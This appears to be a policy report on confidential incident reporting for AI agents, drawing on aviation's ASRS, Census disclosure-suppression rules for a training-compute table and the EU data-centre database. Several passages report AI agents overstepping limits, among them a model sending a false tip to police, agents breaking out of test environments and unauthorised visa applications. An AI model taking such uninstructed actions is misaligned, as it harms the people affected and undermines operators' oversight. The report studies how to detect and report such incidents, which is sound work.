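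Editors can change some details instead of deleting them. In another episode Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. An editor could replace the dates with the intervals "one to three months to detect, less than one month to notify." Researchers could then compare how quickly developers catch their agents' mistakes. A reader who knew the Philadelphia case could still suspect a match, but the wide ranges would fit other incidents too.

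Developers' accounts also contain company vocabulary, such as a project's code name or an in-house label for a level of safeguards. An editor would need to know each company's terms to spot them, and few people outside the companies do.

### What volunteers' reports can show

NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that NASA does not verify the reports and can't confirm their details. An FAA guide adds that honest reporters make errors, and that even senior pilots' estimates of how far a plane dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from flight recorder data. Some people may also slant a report to reduce their blame, although the FAA thinks this is becoming rarer. Others don't report at all because they haven't heard of the system or don't think the event was serious enough.

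As with the state summaries, then, a rise in reports may mean more incidents or only more willingness to report them.

The number of ASRS reports can change for reasons other than safety. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, air traffic controllers filed about 1 percent of all reports until late 2009, when a new FAA program for controllers began sending NASA copies of its own reports. Over the next two years, their share was about 10 percent. A researcher who used reports to measure controllers' mistakes would have seen a large rise, although the main change was in how the reports arrived. Total reports fell by 39 percent between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, after the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

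The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), a review of a separate NASA survey, explains that valid statistical conclusions about a whole population require probability sampling, in which chance decides who is included. ASRS reports are not such a sample because people choose whether to submit them. Researchers can occasionally use other evidence to estimate the share of incidents that went unreported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, which the FAA tracks through several other reporting channels. The study estimated that people reported 91 percent of these collisions, so 910 reports would imply about 1,000 collisions. No one has a comparable estimate for AI agents that escape their test environments.

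Some uses of incident reports don't require rates. In 2023, an alert from NASA led an FAA office to discover that a pilots' chart and a controllers' chart gave different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while waiting. The office arranged a correction. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts since 1976.

Researchers can also study how incidents happen. Dismukes, Young and Sumwalt's *Cockpit Interruptions and Distractions* (1998) reviewed 107 ASRS reports in which crews neglected one task while attending to another. In 69 percent of them, crews neglected to monitor the aircraft's status and position or what the other pilot was doing. They were often distracted by something ordinary, such as talking or programming the flight computer. The 69 percent applies only to those reports, and the study can't establish how often crews get distracted. But the study gives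 airlines a good idea of what to train pilots to watch for. NASA says that ASRS reports also contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans nonessential activities during critical phases of flight. NASA acknowledges that no one can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

### Pooling every flight

Flight recorders log routine flights as well as bad ones, so their data avoid the selection bias of voluntary reports. Airlines share this kind of data through another FAA program, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, holds the data and releases only combined results. An airline can compare its rate of unstable landing approaches, for example, with the rate for the whole industry, but it can't look up a rival's. NASA wrote in 2016 that ASRS was one of 185 sources that the FAA and the industry use to track risk.

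Combined results hide individual airlines well because there are dozens of them. An airline with 5 percent of the flights can subtract its own figures to get the average for everyone else, but it can learn little about any one competitor from that average.

AI developers could pool their agents' activity logs in the same way, but the result would give away more. Suppose the six developers' agents run for 100 million hours in a year, split in the same proportions as their training compute. A therefore has 50 million hours and B has 25 million. The third party announces an industry rate of 10 near misses per million hours, or 1,000 in total. B's own rate is 20, so it had 500 of them. The other five companies must have had the remaining 500. Even if all of those were A's, A's rate would be

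500 ÷ 50 = 10 near misses per million hours.

B now knows that its biggest rival's agents have near misses at half the rate of its own or less. It has also learned that its own agents are worse than average, which is the purpose of the exercise, but in a pool this small it can't learn one without the other.

### Near misses and safe harbors for AI

In its September 2026 brief on incident reporting, GovAI recommends that governments require developers to report near misses as well as incidents, including those during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases, better ways to trace an agent to its developer, rules on which data developers must preserve, and follow-up to make sure they fix problems and share lessons. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but EU rules don't require an outside investigation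 or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

Near misses are valuable partly because there are so many of them. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If AI incidents are even roughly similar, a law that covers only deaths and disasters would miss nearly all the incidents researchers could learn from.

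To encourage early and candid reports, GovAI proposes testing "safe harbors", which would protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports. The FAA's waiver for pilots is a safe harbor for individuals. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026), a software vendor's newsletter, found no equivalent in SAFE, an industry proposal for sharing reports on AI agents. As of August, SAFE had no independent body like NASA to receive reports and no protection from penalties, and its promise to de-identify reports was only a design principle.

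The federal government has been building its own process since October, when President Trump set up an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. On October 16, NIST (the federal standards agency), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published a voluntary guide, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that no one instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. A control near miss falls short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The visa applications would probably qualify as a control incident. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reported that the guide asks developers to share both kinds of event with centers at NIST and the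 NSA, and to tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate.

Reporting may not stay voluntary. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reports. It has 120 days from October 4, or until February 1, 2027, to send the president its recommendations.

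At a meeting on November 12, Emil Michael, the defense official designing the reporting process, described progress on national standards, according to Reuters. The task force also discussed legal relief, but accounts of who would get it differ. The Egyptian outlet Shorouk News, relaying Bloomberg, reported that officials urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious security incidents. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, described relief for companies whose defenses had been overwhelmed by AI-driven attacks. If Geller's version is right, Hugging Face would have qualified for relief, but OpenAI would have had no new reason to come forward.

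The process was still unfinished in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the voluntary deadlines that six companies accepted that month. The deadlines cover internal safety teams, outside auditors, technical controls and board reviews, but not incident reports.

### Whom confidentiality protects

Critics can object that secrecy would mainly protect companies. ASRS protects a pilot who might lose her livelihood over an honest mistake, while an AI safe harbor would protect the business that built the system and profits from it. AI companies also have a poor record of coming forward. Reuters reported that they often disclosed breakouts weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

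Evidence also suggests that compulsory reporting changes behavior. Wei and Heim cite research finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1 percent, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there used the exemption even when the thieves had also stolen the key. A vague safe harbor for AI could invite similar behavior.

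The argument for protection is that companies would otherwise never write the most useful reports. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. A near miss is especially easy to keep quiet because there is no victim to complain. Private sharing among companies doesn't solve this problem for researchers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that have agreed to exchange information on threats and vulnerabilities, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that details of how they use the agreement are unclear.

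But confidentiality alone does not ensure that companies take part. NASA runs a similar system for railroads, and Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies joined. Some later left because they thought it didn't work. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because developers compete fiercely and already resist sharing technical information. The AI industry also has almost no labor unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programs.

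*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a paper from the policy institute IAPS, suggests that developers pay a deposit before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith. The paper also supports safe harbors under a more formal system of regulation.

Aviation combines accountability with confidentiality. Airlines must report certain accidents to the government, while ASRS takes confidential reports of lesser events. Wei and Heim find that reporting systems rarely achieve both accountability and learning, because learning requires candor and the threat of fines discourages it. The same approach for AI would mean mandatory reports to a regulator when someone is harmed, and protected reports of near misses to a body that can't punish anyone.

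Under a version of the FAA's ten-day rule, Anthropic might have qualified for protection in the Philadelphia case, since it told the police soon after it noticed the false tip. But the FAA can also count the ten days from when someone *should* have noticed. If a regulator decided that a competent developer would have caught the message in July, the deadline would have passed two months before Anthropic reported anything. A rule like that would reward companies for monitoring their agents closely, because they couldn't put off the deadline by not looking.

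## A table of training compute under US Census suppression rules

To hide the source of an incident report, an editor often has to cut the details that make it useful. Figures such as training compute are easier to protect because an agency can publish only the sum of several companies' numbers. The US Census Bureau has long had rules for deciding which sums of business figures are safe to publish. The US government also once planned to collect the figures that a table of training compute would need.

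### The 2024 proposal

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, proposed that AI developers report to it every quarter. The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) set two triggers for reporting: a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, a cluster at that limit would reach the training threshold in about 12 days.

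Companies would have told BIS each quarter what they planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions about their training activities, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected and how the models did in safety tests, and companies would have had 30 days to answer. The proposal counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Without that rule, two companies could report figures that differ by a factor of two for identical training runs, and the total would mean little.

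The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Its confidentiality clause, in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, covers information the president deems confidential or a company asks to keep confidential. The government may not publish this information unless the president decides that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Anyone who willfully breaks the rule risks a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats every answer to its surveys as confidential and leaves decisions about exceptions to an under secretary.

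Neither the clause nor the survey rules mention totals. A related rule, on the side deals that American arms makers offer foreign buyers, expressly lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) use combined data in a report to Congress, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidentiality*. BIS has also published totals from surveys. After it surveyed the space industry under the same law, it released the results only in aggregated form. A table of total training compute would therefore have had a precedent.

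The plan lapsed after President Trump, on January 20, 2025, revoked the executive order it was meant to carry out, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). In July 2026 the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, still did not contain the section that the plan would have added. The executive order of June 2026 asks developers for early access to their models but does not require them to submit anything, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026). Commerce has since introduced one mandatory report on computing hardware. Under the rules described in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data Centers* (2026), US-headquartered companies that receive advanced chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need no license but must report monthly.

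The 2024 proposal gave one figure about the companies it would cover. BIS had sent developers a compulsory survey that January, and eight months later it estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" were above the thresholds. Because that range includes zero, a reader can't tell whether any company was.

### What the second-largest company can work out

The Census Bureau surveys businesses under a law that forbids it to publish anything that identifies one company's data. *A History of the Economic Census and Disclosure Avoidance* (McKenna 2019) reports that by 1930 the Bureau normally published figures for any industry with at least three establishments, but withheld some because a single establishment produced most of the output. Since 2002 it has used a more exact test, the p-percent rule, to decide what to withhold.

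The rule applies to each cell, or single entry, in a table. Wang (2015), in a Census Bureau presentation, uses T for the cell's total, L for the largest company's figure and S for the second-largest company's figure. The second-largest company can subtract its own figure from the total:

T − S = L + R

Here R is the remainder, the combined figure for everyone else. The second-largest company doesn't know R, but it knows that R can't be negative, so L can't be more than T − S. This ceiling is too high by exactly R. If R is small compared with L, the ceiling is nearly the true figure. The agency therefore withholds the total when

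T − L − S < (p ÷ 100) × L.

Checking this one pair of companies is enough to protect the others. Any smaller company has less to subtract, so its ceiling for L is further above L. The largest company can find a ceiling for the second largest in the same way. That ceiling is also too high by R, but R is a larger percentage of the smaller figure.

The example register's total of 100 passes the p-percent rule. A has 50 and B has 25, which leaves 25 for the other developers, or 50 percent of A's figure. An agency could publish this total at any p up to 50.

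The regulator might also want to show what kinds of model the compute went into:

| Training compute | A | B | C | D | E | F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 40 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 64 |
| Image and video models | 10 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 36 |
| All models | 50 | 25 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 100 |

The remainder in the language cell is 64 − 40 − 20 = 4, which is 10 percent of A's 40, so the cell fails if p is 15. B could subtract its 20 from 64 and conclude that A used at most 44. The image and video cell passes, because the remainder after subtracting A's 10 and C's 9 is 17, far more than 15 percent of 10. But the regulator has to withhold that cell too and publish only the grand total of 100, because anyone could subtract 36 from 100 to get the language cell's 64.

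The regulator could still publish some breakdowns of the total. Suppose every developer spends 80 percent of its compute on initial training and 20 percent on refining the model. The cells are then 80 and 20, and in each the remainder is still 50 percent of A's figure, so the regulator can publish both. A breakdown fails the rule when the companies divide their compute differently, as they do here, where A and B do nearly all the language training. Researchers studying how developers specialize are therefore likely to find the cells they need missing.

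### Secret parameters and the (n,k) rule

Before 2002 the Census Bureau used the (n,k) rule, which withholds a cell if its n largest contributors make up more than k percent of the total. With n = 2 and k = 85, the rule would withhold the language cell, where A and B have about 94 percent, but not the register's total, where they have 75 percent.

At these settings, the (n,k) rule withholds every cell that the p-percent rule withholds at p = 15, and also some that are reasonably safe. For example, a cell with contributions of 45, 45 and 10 fails the (n,k) rule because the top two contributors account for 90 percent of the total. But it passes the p-percent rule, because each of those two can only work out that the other contributed at most 55, which is 22 percent above the true figure.

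The Census Bureau kept its n and k confidential, and McKenna describes the newer rule without giving a value for p. An intruder who knew these values could estimate a developer's figure more closely. If B knew that p was 15, it could infer from the publication of the total that the remainder was at least 15 percent of A's figure. That would lower its upper bound for A from 75 to 75 ÷ 1.15, or about 65.

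Some agencies publish their suppression rules anyway. *Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (1994) describes one published by the Agriculture Department's Economic Research Service. A survey total needed at least three respondents, and each had to make up less than 60 percent of it. Anyone who knew the rule could infer from a published total of 100 that A had less than 60.

The same agency could publish a total that broke its 60 percent limit if the dominant respondent agreed in writing. With the same exception, the regulator could publish totals for both types of model if A, the company that the language total exposes, agreed. The next most exposed company would be B. A could subtract its own 40 from the total of 64 and find that B has at most 24, which is 20 percent above B's actual figure, so B is still protected at p = 15. A might refuse, because B could then estimate A's language training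 compute more closely than A could estimate B's.

### Hiding a second cell, and checking that it worked

Statisticians call a cell that fails the test a primary suppression. A complementary suppression is a cell that the agency withholds only to stop people from working out a primary one. The Census Bureau prints a "D" in place of either, so a reader can't tell which is which. According to its *About Data Privacy on Business & the Economy*, withholding cells does not change the higher-level totals.

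Larger tables need more complementary suppressions. In a table with industries down the side and counties across the top, each primary suppression usually needs a partner in its row, another in its column, and a fourth cell where those two meet. Suppose that an agency withholds the sales of bakeries and breweries in North and South counties. A reader who subtracts the published cells from the row and column totals can work out these sums:

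| | North | South | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakeries | D | D | 30 |
| Breweries | D | D | 20 |
| Sum | 35 | 15 | 50 |

If North's bakeries sold x, then South's bakeries sold 30 − x, North's breweries 35 − x and South's breweries x − 15. None of these can be negative, so x must be between 15 and 30. The Census Bureau calls this range the feasibility interval. For a large set of tables, a computer finds the interval by linear programming, a method for finding the highest and lowest values a quantity can take given a list of sums and limits.

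The audit compares the feasibility interval with the protection the agency wanted. Suppose the true figure is 28 and the agency wants readers to consider anything within 15 percent of it possible, or about 23.8 to 32.2. The interval stops at 30, short of 32.2, so the cell fails the strict check, even though the interval is 15 wide and the agency needed only 8.4. McKenna reports that many people accept an interval that is wide enough in this way, and call it "sliding protection". If a cell has too little protection, the agency withholds more cells. In 1992, Census staff added these by hand.

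Programs also have to choose which extra cells to withhold. Early Census software counted every withheld cell as an equal loss, so it hid as few cells as possible. Later software measured the loss by the value in each cell, so it favored hiding small cells. If the register had a third type of model with a small total, the regulator could hide that cell with the language cell and publish the image and video figure. But if D were the only company in the small cell, it could subtract its own figure and recover the language total. This is why McKenna says an audit should ideally test how well suppression protects each company's contribution, not only the cells.

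### What real business tables lose

According to Wang, the economic census, which the Bureau conducts every five years, has about 1 million primary suppressions in each of 18 sectors, or about 18 million withheld figures before any complementary suppressions. The number is so large partly because the tables are detailed. An industry with thousands of companies nationally may have only two in a particular county.

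The example register reaches that point after one division into two types, with two of its three figures suppressed. Dividing it further by country or by quarter would be unlikely to make either figure publishable.

The Census Bureau publishes the number of establishments in every cell, even when it withholds the value, because it doesn't consider counts to be disclosures. If the register followed the same rule, researchers would learn that four developers train language models and six train image and video models. These counts are mostly harmless because companies advertise their models. A count of developers planning a large run in the next six months would be more sensitive. If the regulator reported that only one developer had such a plan, that developer would learn that none of its rivals did.

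Changing the categories causes further losses. When the Bureau adopted a new list of industries in 1997, it tried to publish tables comparing the old list with the new one so that users could follow trends. Each table gave readers more totals they could use to work out the cells withheld from the other, so the Bureau could produce the comparison only for very large areas, and it withheld more than it needed to. BIS planned to raise its thresholds as the technology advanced, so researchers following AI developers over several years would have had the same problem.

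### When outsiders already have an estimate

The p-percent rule assumes that B knows nothing about the smaller companies except that their figures aren't negative. But B can look up public estimates, so a total that passes the rule can still make B's estimate of A considerably more precise.

If outside estimates are accurate to within 30 percent, B can estimate A's 50 to within 15 units without the total. With the total, B has to estimate only the remainder, which is half of A's figure, so its possible error falls to 7.5 units. In the language cell, the remainder is a tenth of A's figure, so publishing the total would cut B's error to a tenth. The ratio in the p-percent rule therefore also measures how much the second-largest company gains from a total, as long as outsiders estimate every company about equally well.

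A stricter version, the pq rule, takes this into account. The agency chooses a number q for how closely outsiders can already estimate a contributor's figure, in percent, and withholds the total when

q × R < p × L.

If q is 100, this is the ordinary p-percent rule. With p = 15, the register's total fails once q drops below 30. Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's total computing capacity runs from 28 percent below the central estimate to 26 percent above it, and its range for Google DeepMind's runs from 36 percent below to 61 percent above. An agency using this rule would have to withhold the total if outsiders could estimate the smaller companies' capacity as closely as OpenAI's, but could publish it if they could estimate that capacity only as closely as Google DeepMind's.

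Even the training compute estimates that Epoch AI calls confident may be off by a factor of three, so if the central estimate for A is 50, the real figure could be anywhere from 17 to 150. If the estimates for the other companies are equally uncertain, their combined compute is at least 17, so an ordinary reader who sees the total of 100 can lower A's upper bound from 150 to 83. B, which knows its own figure, can lower it to 67. Neither can raise the lower bound, so even B can only place A's figure between 17 and 67.

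These examples treat the errors in each company's estimate as separate, but outsiders often make the same error for every company. For example, they may assume that chips run at 30 percent of their peak speed when every developer achieves 40 percent. All their estimates are then a quarter too low, and those for the register add up to 75. Once the regulator publishes the true total of 100, outsiders can multiply every estimate by 4/3 and get all six figures exactly right. Real errors are partly shared and partly particular to one company, so the improvement would be smaller. Researchers and rivals could both still use the single official number to improve all their estimates.

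Quarterly publication also lets readers subtract one total from the next. Suppose the register keeps a running total, and in the next quarter A adds 40 units, B adds 4 and D adds 1. The new total of 145 passes the p-percent rule, because A now has 90 and the remainder of 26 is 29 percent of that. But readers can see that the total grew by 45. B subtracts its own 4 and learns that A's new training took at most 41 units, close to the true figure of 40. The regulator has to apply the rule to the change as well as to the total. In this case, it would have to skip the quarter or wait until other companies had trained more.

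### Wide bands

The Census Bureau sometimes prints a range where it would otherwise print a "D". In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered its statistical bureaus to prefer this kind of approach, called coarsening, which means releasing less detailed data (Economic Innovation Group, *a new threat to economic data*). The order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), also permits suppression only as a last resort and bans adding random noise, the main alternative to suppression, according to the Data Foundation's *DAO 216-26 Fact Sheet* (2026). BIS is not one of the statistical bureaus, so the order would not have applied to its table, but ranges would have suited the table better than blank cells.

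To protect A's 40 at p = 15, B must be unable to rule out that A has as much as 46. B can subtract its own 20 from the highest possible language total, so that total has to be at least 66. A band of "60 to 70" is wide enough, but "60 to 65" is not. The regulator would give the other cell a matching band of "30 to 40". Researchers would then learn roughly what they wanted to know, whereas two "D"s would have told them almost nothing.

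B could estimate A's language compute more precisely with public estimates accurate to within 30 percent. Those estimates alone would place it between 28 and 52, and the band of 60 to 70 would narrow this to between 35 and 47. A wider band of 50 to 75 would not narrow it at all, but researchers would still learn that language models take at least half of all training compute.

### The share of the largest companies

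Economists often describe an industry by the share of its output that the four largest companies produce. Publishing this share reveals little about any one company in an industry with hundreds, but it can expose the smallest developers when there are only six. The table shows what rivals could work out if the regulator published one measure of concentration alongside the total of 100.

| Measure | Value | What a rival can work out |
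|---|---|---|
| Share of the two largest | 75 percent | B gets A's 50 exactly |
| Share of the three largest | 87 percent | B learns that A has at most 62 |
| Share of the four largest | 95 percent | E gets F's 2 exactly, and F gets E's 3 |
| Herfindahl–Hirschman index | 3,346 | B learns that A has at most 52 |

The last measure, which competition authorities use, is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares. B can subtract the square of its own share, 25², from the total of 3,346, which leaves 2,721. A's share can't be more than the square root of this, about 52 percent, so B can estimate A's figure to within 5 percent.

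The share of the three largest is the only one of these that passes the p-percent rule at p = 15, for both the top three and the bottom three. It is also quite informative, since it would be 50 percent if all six companies were the same size. But a researcher couldn't tell from it whether A had 50 units or the three leaders had 29 each. And if B could estimate C's compute to within 30 percent, B could calculate A's to within about 7 percent. A rounded statement, such as "the three largest developers account for more than three quarters", would be safer and support most of the same conclusions about concentration.

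### Older figures

The regulator could also delay publication. At OpenAI's recent pace of growth, as estimated by Epoch AI, a two-year-old figure would be about a seventeenth of the current one. A rival that knew A's exact old figure would have to guess how much A had grown since then. If it thought A had grown between 10-fold and 25-fold, it could infer from the old figure of 50 only that A now had between 500 and 1,250 units, a wider range than Epoch AI's direct estimate of OpenAI's capacity. Delay is also a common safeguard when competitors pool figures, because antitrust law limits how they may share current data.

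Two-year-old data would be nearly as good as new data for research on how the industry has grown or whether it has become more concentrated. They would be of little use for judging whether developers are about to train much larger models. The six-month forecasts in the 2024 proposal would have helped with that.

Old figures can still reveal how a company trains its models. If an old table let B calculate how much compute A had used for a well-known model, B could compare that amount with its own and learn how efficient A's training methods were. A may still be using those methods long after it has replaced the model.

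## The European database on data centres

The European Union collects confidential reports on the data centres where AI training takes place, whereas the United States never collected the figures for a table of training compute. Every year, the operators of large data centres send figures on energy, water and capacity to a European database, and the European Commission publishes totals and averages for each country.

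### What goes in and what comes out

The European Commission's *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) covers data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, meaning the combined power rating of their servers, storage and network equipment. Each site has its own report, due by May 15 for the previous calendar year, even if one company runs several sites in the same country. The report names the site, its owner, its operator and its municipality. It also gives 24 indicators, including total energy use, the IT equipment's energy use, water use, reused heat, server capacity and data traffic.

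For each country and for the EU as a whole, the Commission publishes the number of reporting sites, how many fall into each of five size bands, and their total IT power, energy use and water use. It also publishes averages of four efficiency ratios, overall and for each size band and type of site. It publishes nothing on server capacity or traffic.

The average for a size band or type appears only if the category contains at least three sites. The regulation sets no minimum for a country's totals or its overall averages. The minimum applies to sites, not companies, so three sites that belong to one company would meet it.

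Article 5(5) makes all information about individual sites confidential. It classes this information as affecting operators' commercial interests, which lets officials refuse requests for it under the EU's laws on access to documents and environmental information.

### A duty to publish and a duty to keep secret

The regulation implements the Energy Efficiency Directive, a 2023 EU law that requires governments to make operators publish much of the same information themselves, site by site. The directive exempts trade secrets, and sites that serve only defence and civil protection. *EU Reporting Scheme for data centres Explained* (2024), a guide from the industry association EUDCA, calls the two laws' approaches "hard to reconcile" and says each government has to choose between them. Read strictly, Article 5(5) binds only the Commission and governments, so an operator could publish its figures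 while officials kept their copies secret. But a government that has to treat a figure as a commercial secret is unlikely to force a company to publish it.

*How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) traces the origin of the confidentiality clause. The Commission's first draft, in December 2023, provided only for publishing aggregated data. Early in 2024, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, each proposed the same new article making site-level information confidential. The final text that March contained the article almost word for word. The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal.

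AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* quotes the lobby group's worry about "access requests from competitors and NGOs". The concern about competitors is the usual argument for business confidentiality, since a rival could learn from a site's energy use how busy it is and how fast it is growing. The concern about NGOs is a weaker argument, because campaigners want the figures to judge a site's effect on local grids and water supplies. Neither investigation reports an argument about physical security, which would apply better to a site's location than to its water use.

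Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules, in particular the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information. One of them, Kristina Irion, said officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

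The Commission's own reason for the clause, according to Schmidt and Joyner's sources, is that operators might stop reporting if their figures became public. This is hard to test because the clause has applied from the start, but most operators didn't report even with that protection.

### The first round

The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) analysed the first round of reports, which covered 2023. The consultancy EY and two research institutes wrote it. They signed a confidentiality declaration and received only the indicators they needed, with no company names and only the country for each location.

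The analysts counted 770 reporting sites out of an estimated 2,199, or 35 percent. Germany had 335 of its 456 sites in the database, while Sweden had 7 of 103. Six countries contributed nothing. One of them, Estonia, had sent ranges for three sites instead of exact figures, and the analysts left these out. They could have included these sites by adding the low ends and the high ends separately, which would have made the EU total a range.

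The 35 percent is a rough figure because the estimate of 2,199 comes largely from an online directory that operators join voluntarily, and the 770 include about 100 sites below the 500 kW threshold.

The reporting sites had 3,739 megawatts (MW) of IT power, and used 14,088 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of energy and 6.2 million cubic metres of water. The averages were:

| Ratio | What it measures | EU average |
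|---|---|---|
| Power usage effectiveness (PUE) | Total energy divided by the energy the IT equipment uses | 1.36 |
| Water usage effectiveness (WUE) | Litres of water per kilowatt-hour of IT energy | 0.58 |
| Energy reuse factor | Share of energy reused as heat elsewhere | About 2 percent |
| Renewable energy factor | Share of energy from renewable sources | 86 percent |

A PUE of 1 would mean that all the energy reached the IT equipment, with none used for cooling or lighting. For comparison, the analysts cite Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate of 1.4 for the United States in 2023, which is close to the EU average.

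Only 77 percent of the sites passed all the analysts' plausibility checks. According to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*, some operators reported that their IT equipment had used more energy than the whole building. The analysts' tables are also inconsistent. One gives an average of 17 MW of IT power per site, but dividing the published total by the number of sites gives about 5 MW. A few operators probably entered their figures in the wrong units.

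The database would be of limited use for studying AI even if every report were correct. The analysts found that the measure of server capacity may not capture servers built around GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Operators of colocation centres, where customers install their own machines, may not know what those machines run.

Operators have since faced two more reporting deadlines, in May 2025 and May 2026. The European Commission posts aggregated data on an online dashboard, but the 2025 study covers only the first round.

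### One site in Latvia, 335 in Germany

Latvia had one reporting site, so its national figures describe that site alone: 0.70 MW of IT power, 6.30 GWh of energy use, 60 cubic metres of water use and a PUE of 1.40. A reader can also calculate that the site's IT equipment averaged about 73 percent of its rated power. The equipment used 4.5 GWh (6.30 divided by 1.40) and would have used 6.1 GWh at full power for all 8,760 hours of the year.

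Croatia, Hungary and Malta also had one reporting site each. These four sites are still protected because outsiders may not know which site reported; Latvia, for example, has an estimated 25. That protection depends on the other 24 not reporting, and it doesn't work against a supplier or former employee who knows that the company filed.

Luxembourg had two reporting sites, with 11.2 MW between them. The published size bands show that one had 1 to 2 MW and the other more than 10 MW. The larger site must therefore have had between 10 and 10.2 MW, and the smaller between 1 and 1.2 MW. Only the smaller site reported both figures needed to calculate a PUE, so the national average of 1.37 is that site's PUE.

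Having more sites doesn't always help. In Belgium, 16 sites reported and 15 of them gave their IT power, which came to 236 MW. The size bands show two sites of 100 to 500 kW, four of 500 to 1,000 kW, three of 1 to 2 MW, five of 2 to 10 MW and one above 10 MW. The 14 smaller sites therefore had at least 15 MW and at most 61 MW, which leaves the largest with

236 − 61 = 175 MW to 236 − 15 = 221 MW.

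Anyone can now estimate the water use of Belgium's largest reporting site to within about 12 percent, although the regulation makes that figure confidential. The published water averages for the middle three size bands are so low that the sites in them must have used less than a tenth of the country's 1.24 million cubic metres. Nearly all the rest must have gone to the largest site, unless the site that did not report its IT power also used a lot of water.

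Germany had 22 sites above 10 MW, so the same arithmetic shows only that each had between 10 and 446 MW.

Requiring three sites for every published figure would have hidden the figures for Latvia and Luxembourg, but not Belgium. A dominance rule would have hidden Belgium's too, because its largest site accounted for at least 74 percent of the total. The Commission could also have merged Belgium's two largest size bands. Readers could then have worked out only that the largest site had between 38 and 221 MW, and researchers would have lost only one detail of the country's size distribution.

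### Two kinds of average

The regulation requires the Commission to weight each site by its total energy use when it averages the ratios. Suppose that a large site uses 100 GWh and has a PUE of 1.2, while a small one uses 10 GWh and has a PUE of 2.0. The unweighted average is 1.6. The weighted average is much lower:

(1.2 × 100 + 2.0 × 10) ÷ 110 ≈ 1.27.

The weighted figure suits a researcher who wants to know how much electricity the industry uses for cooling, because it describes the average unit of energy. The unweighted figure describes the average site, so it would better show how many operators need to improve. The two differ in the real data because larger sites are more efficient. The average PUE was 1.64 for sites of 500 to 1,000 kW and 1.21 for those above 10 MW. Combining the size bands' averages in proportion to their number of sites gives an approximate unweighted average of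 1.53, compared with the published 1.36.

Weighting also exposes the largest contributor. Belgium's weighted PUE was 1.15, but the averages for the three size bands that the Commission could publish were 1.44, 1.60 and 1.86. Only the largest site could have pulled the national figure down so far, so its PUE must be below 1.15. In an unweighted average, it would have counted for one-fifteenth. The example register has the same problem, since weighting by training compute would give developer A half the weight in any average, compared with a sixth without weighting.

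### What the missing sites could be using

Suppose a country has 100 data centres and 40 of them report using 800 GWh in total, an average of 20 GWh each. That is about the EU average for reporting sites, but the median is only 8 GWh because a few very large sites raise the average. A researcher's estimate of the national total depends on what they assume about the other 60.

| Assumption about the 60 missing sites | Their energy use | National total |
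|---|---|---|
| They use nothing | 0 GWh | 800 GWh |
| Each matches the median reporting site | 480 GWh | 1,280 GWh |
| Each matches the average reporting site | 1,200 GWh | 2,000 GWh |
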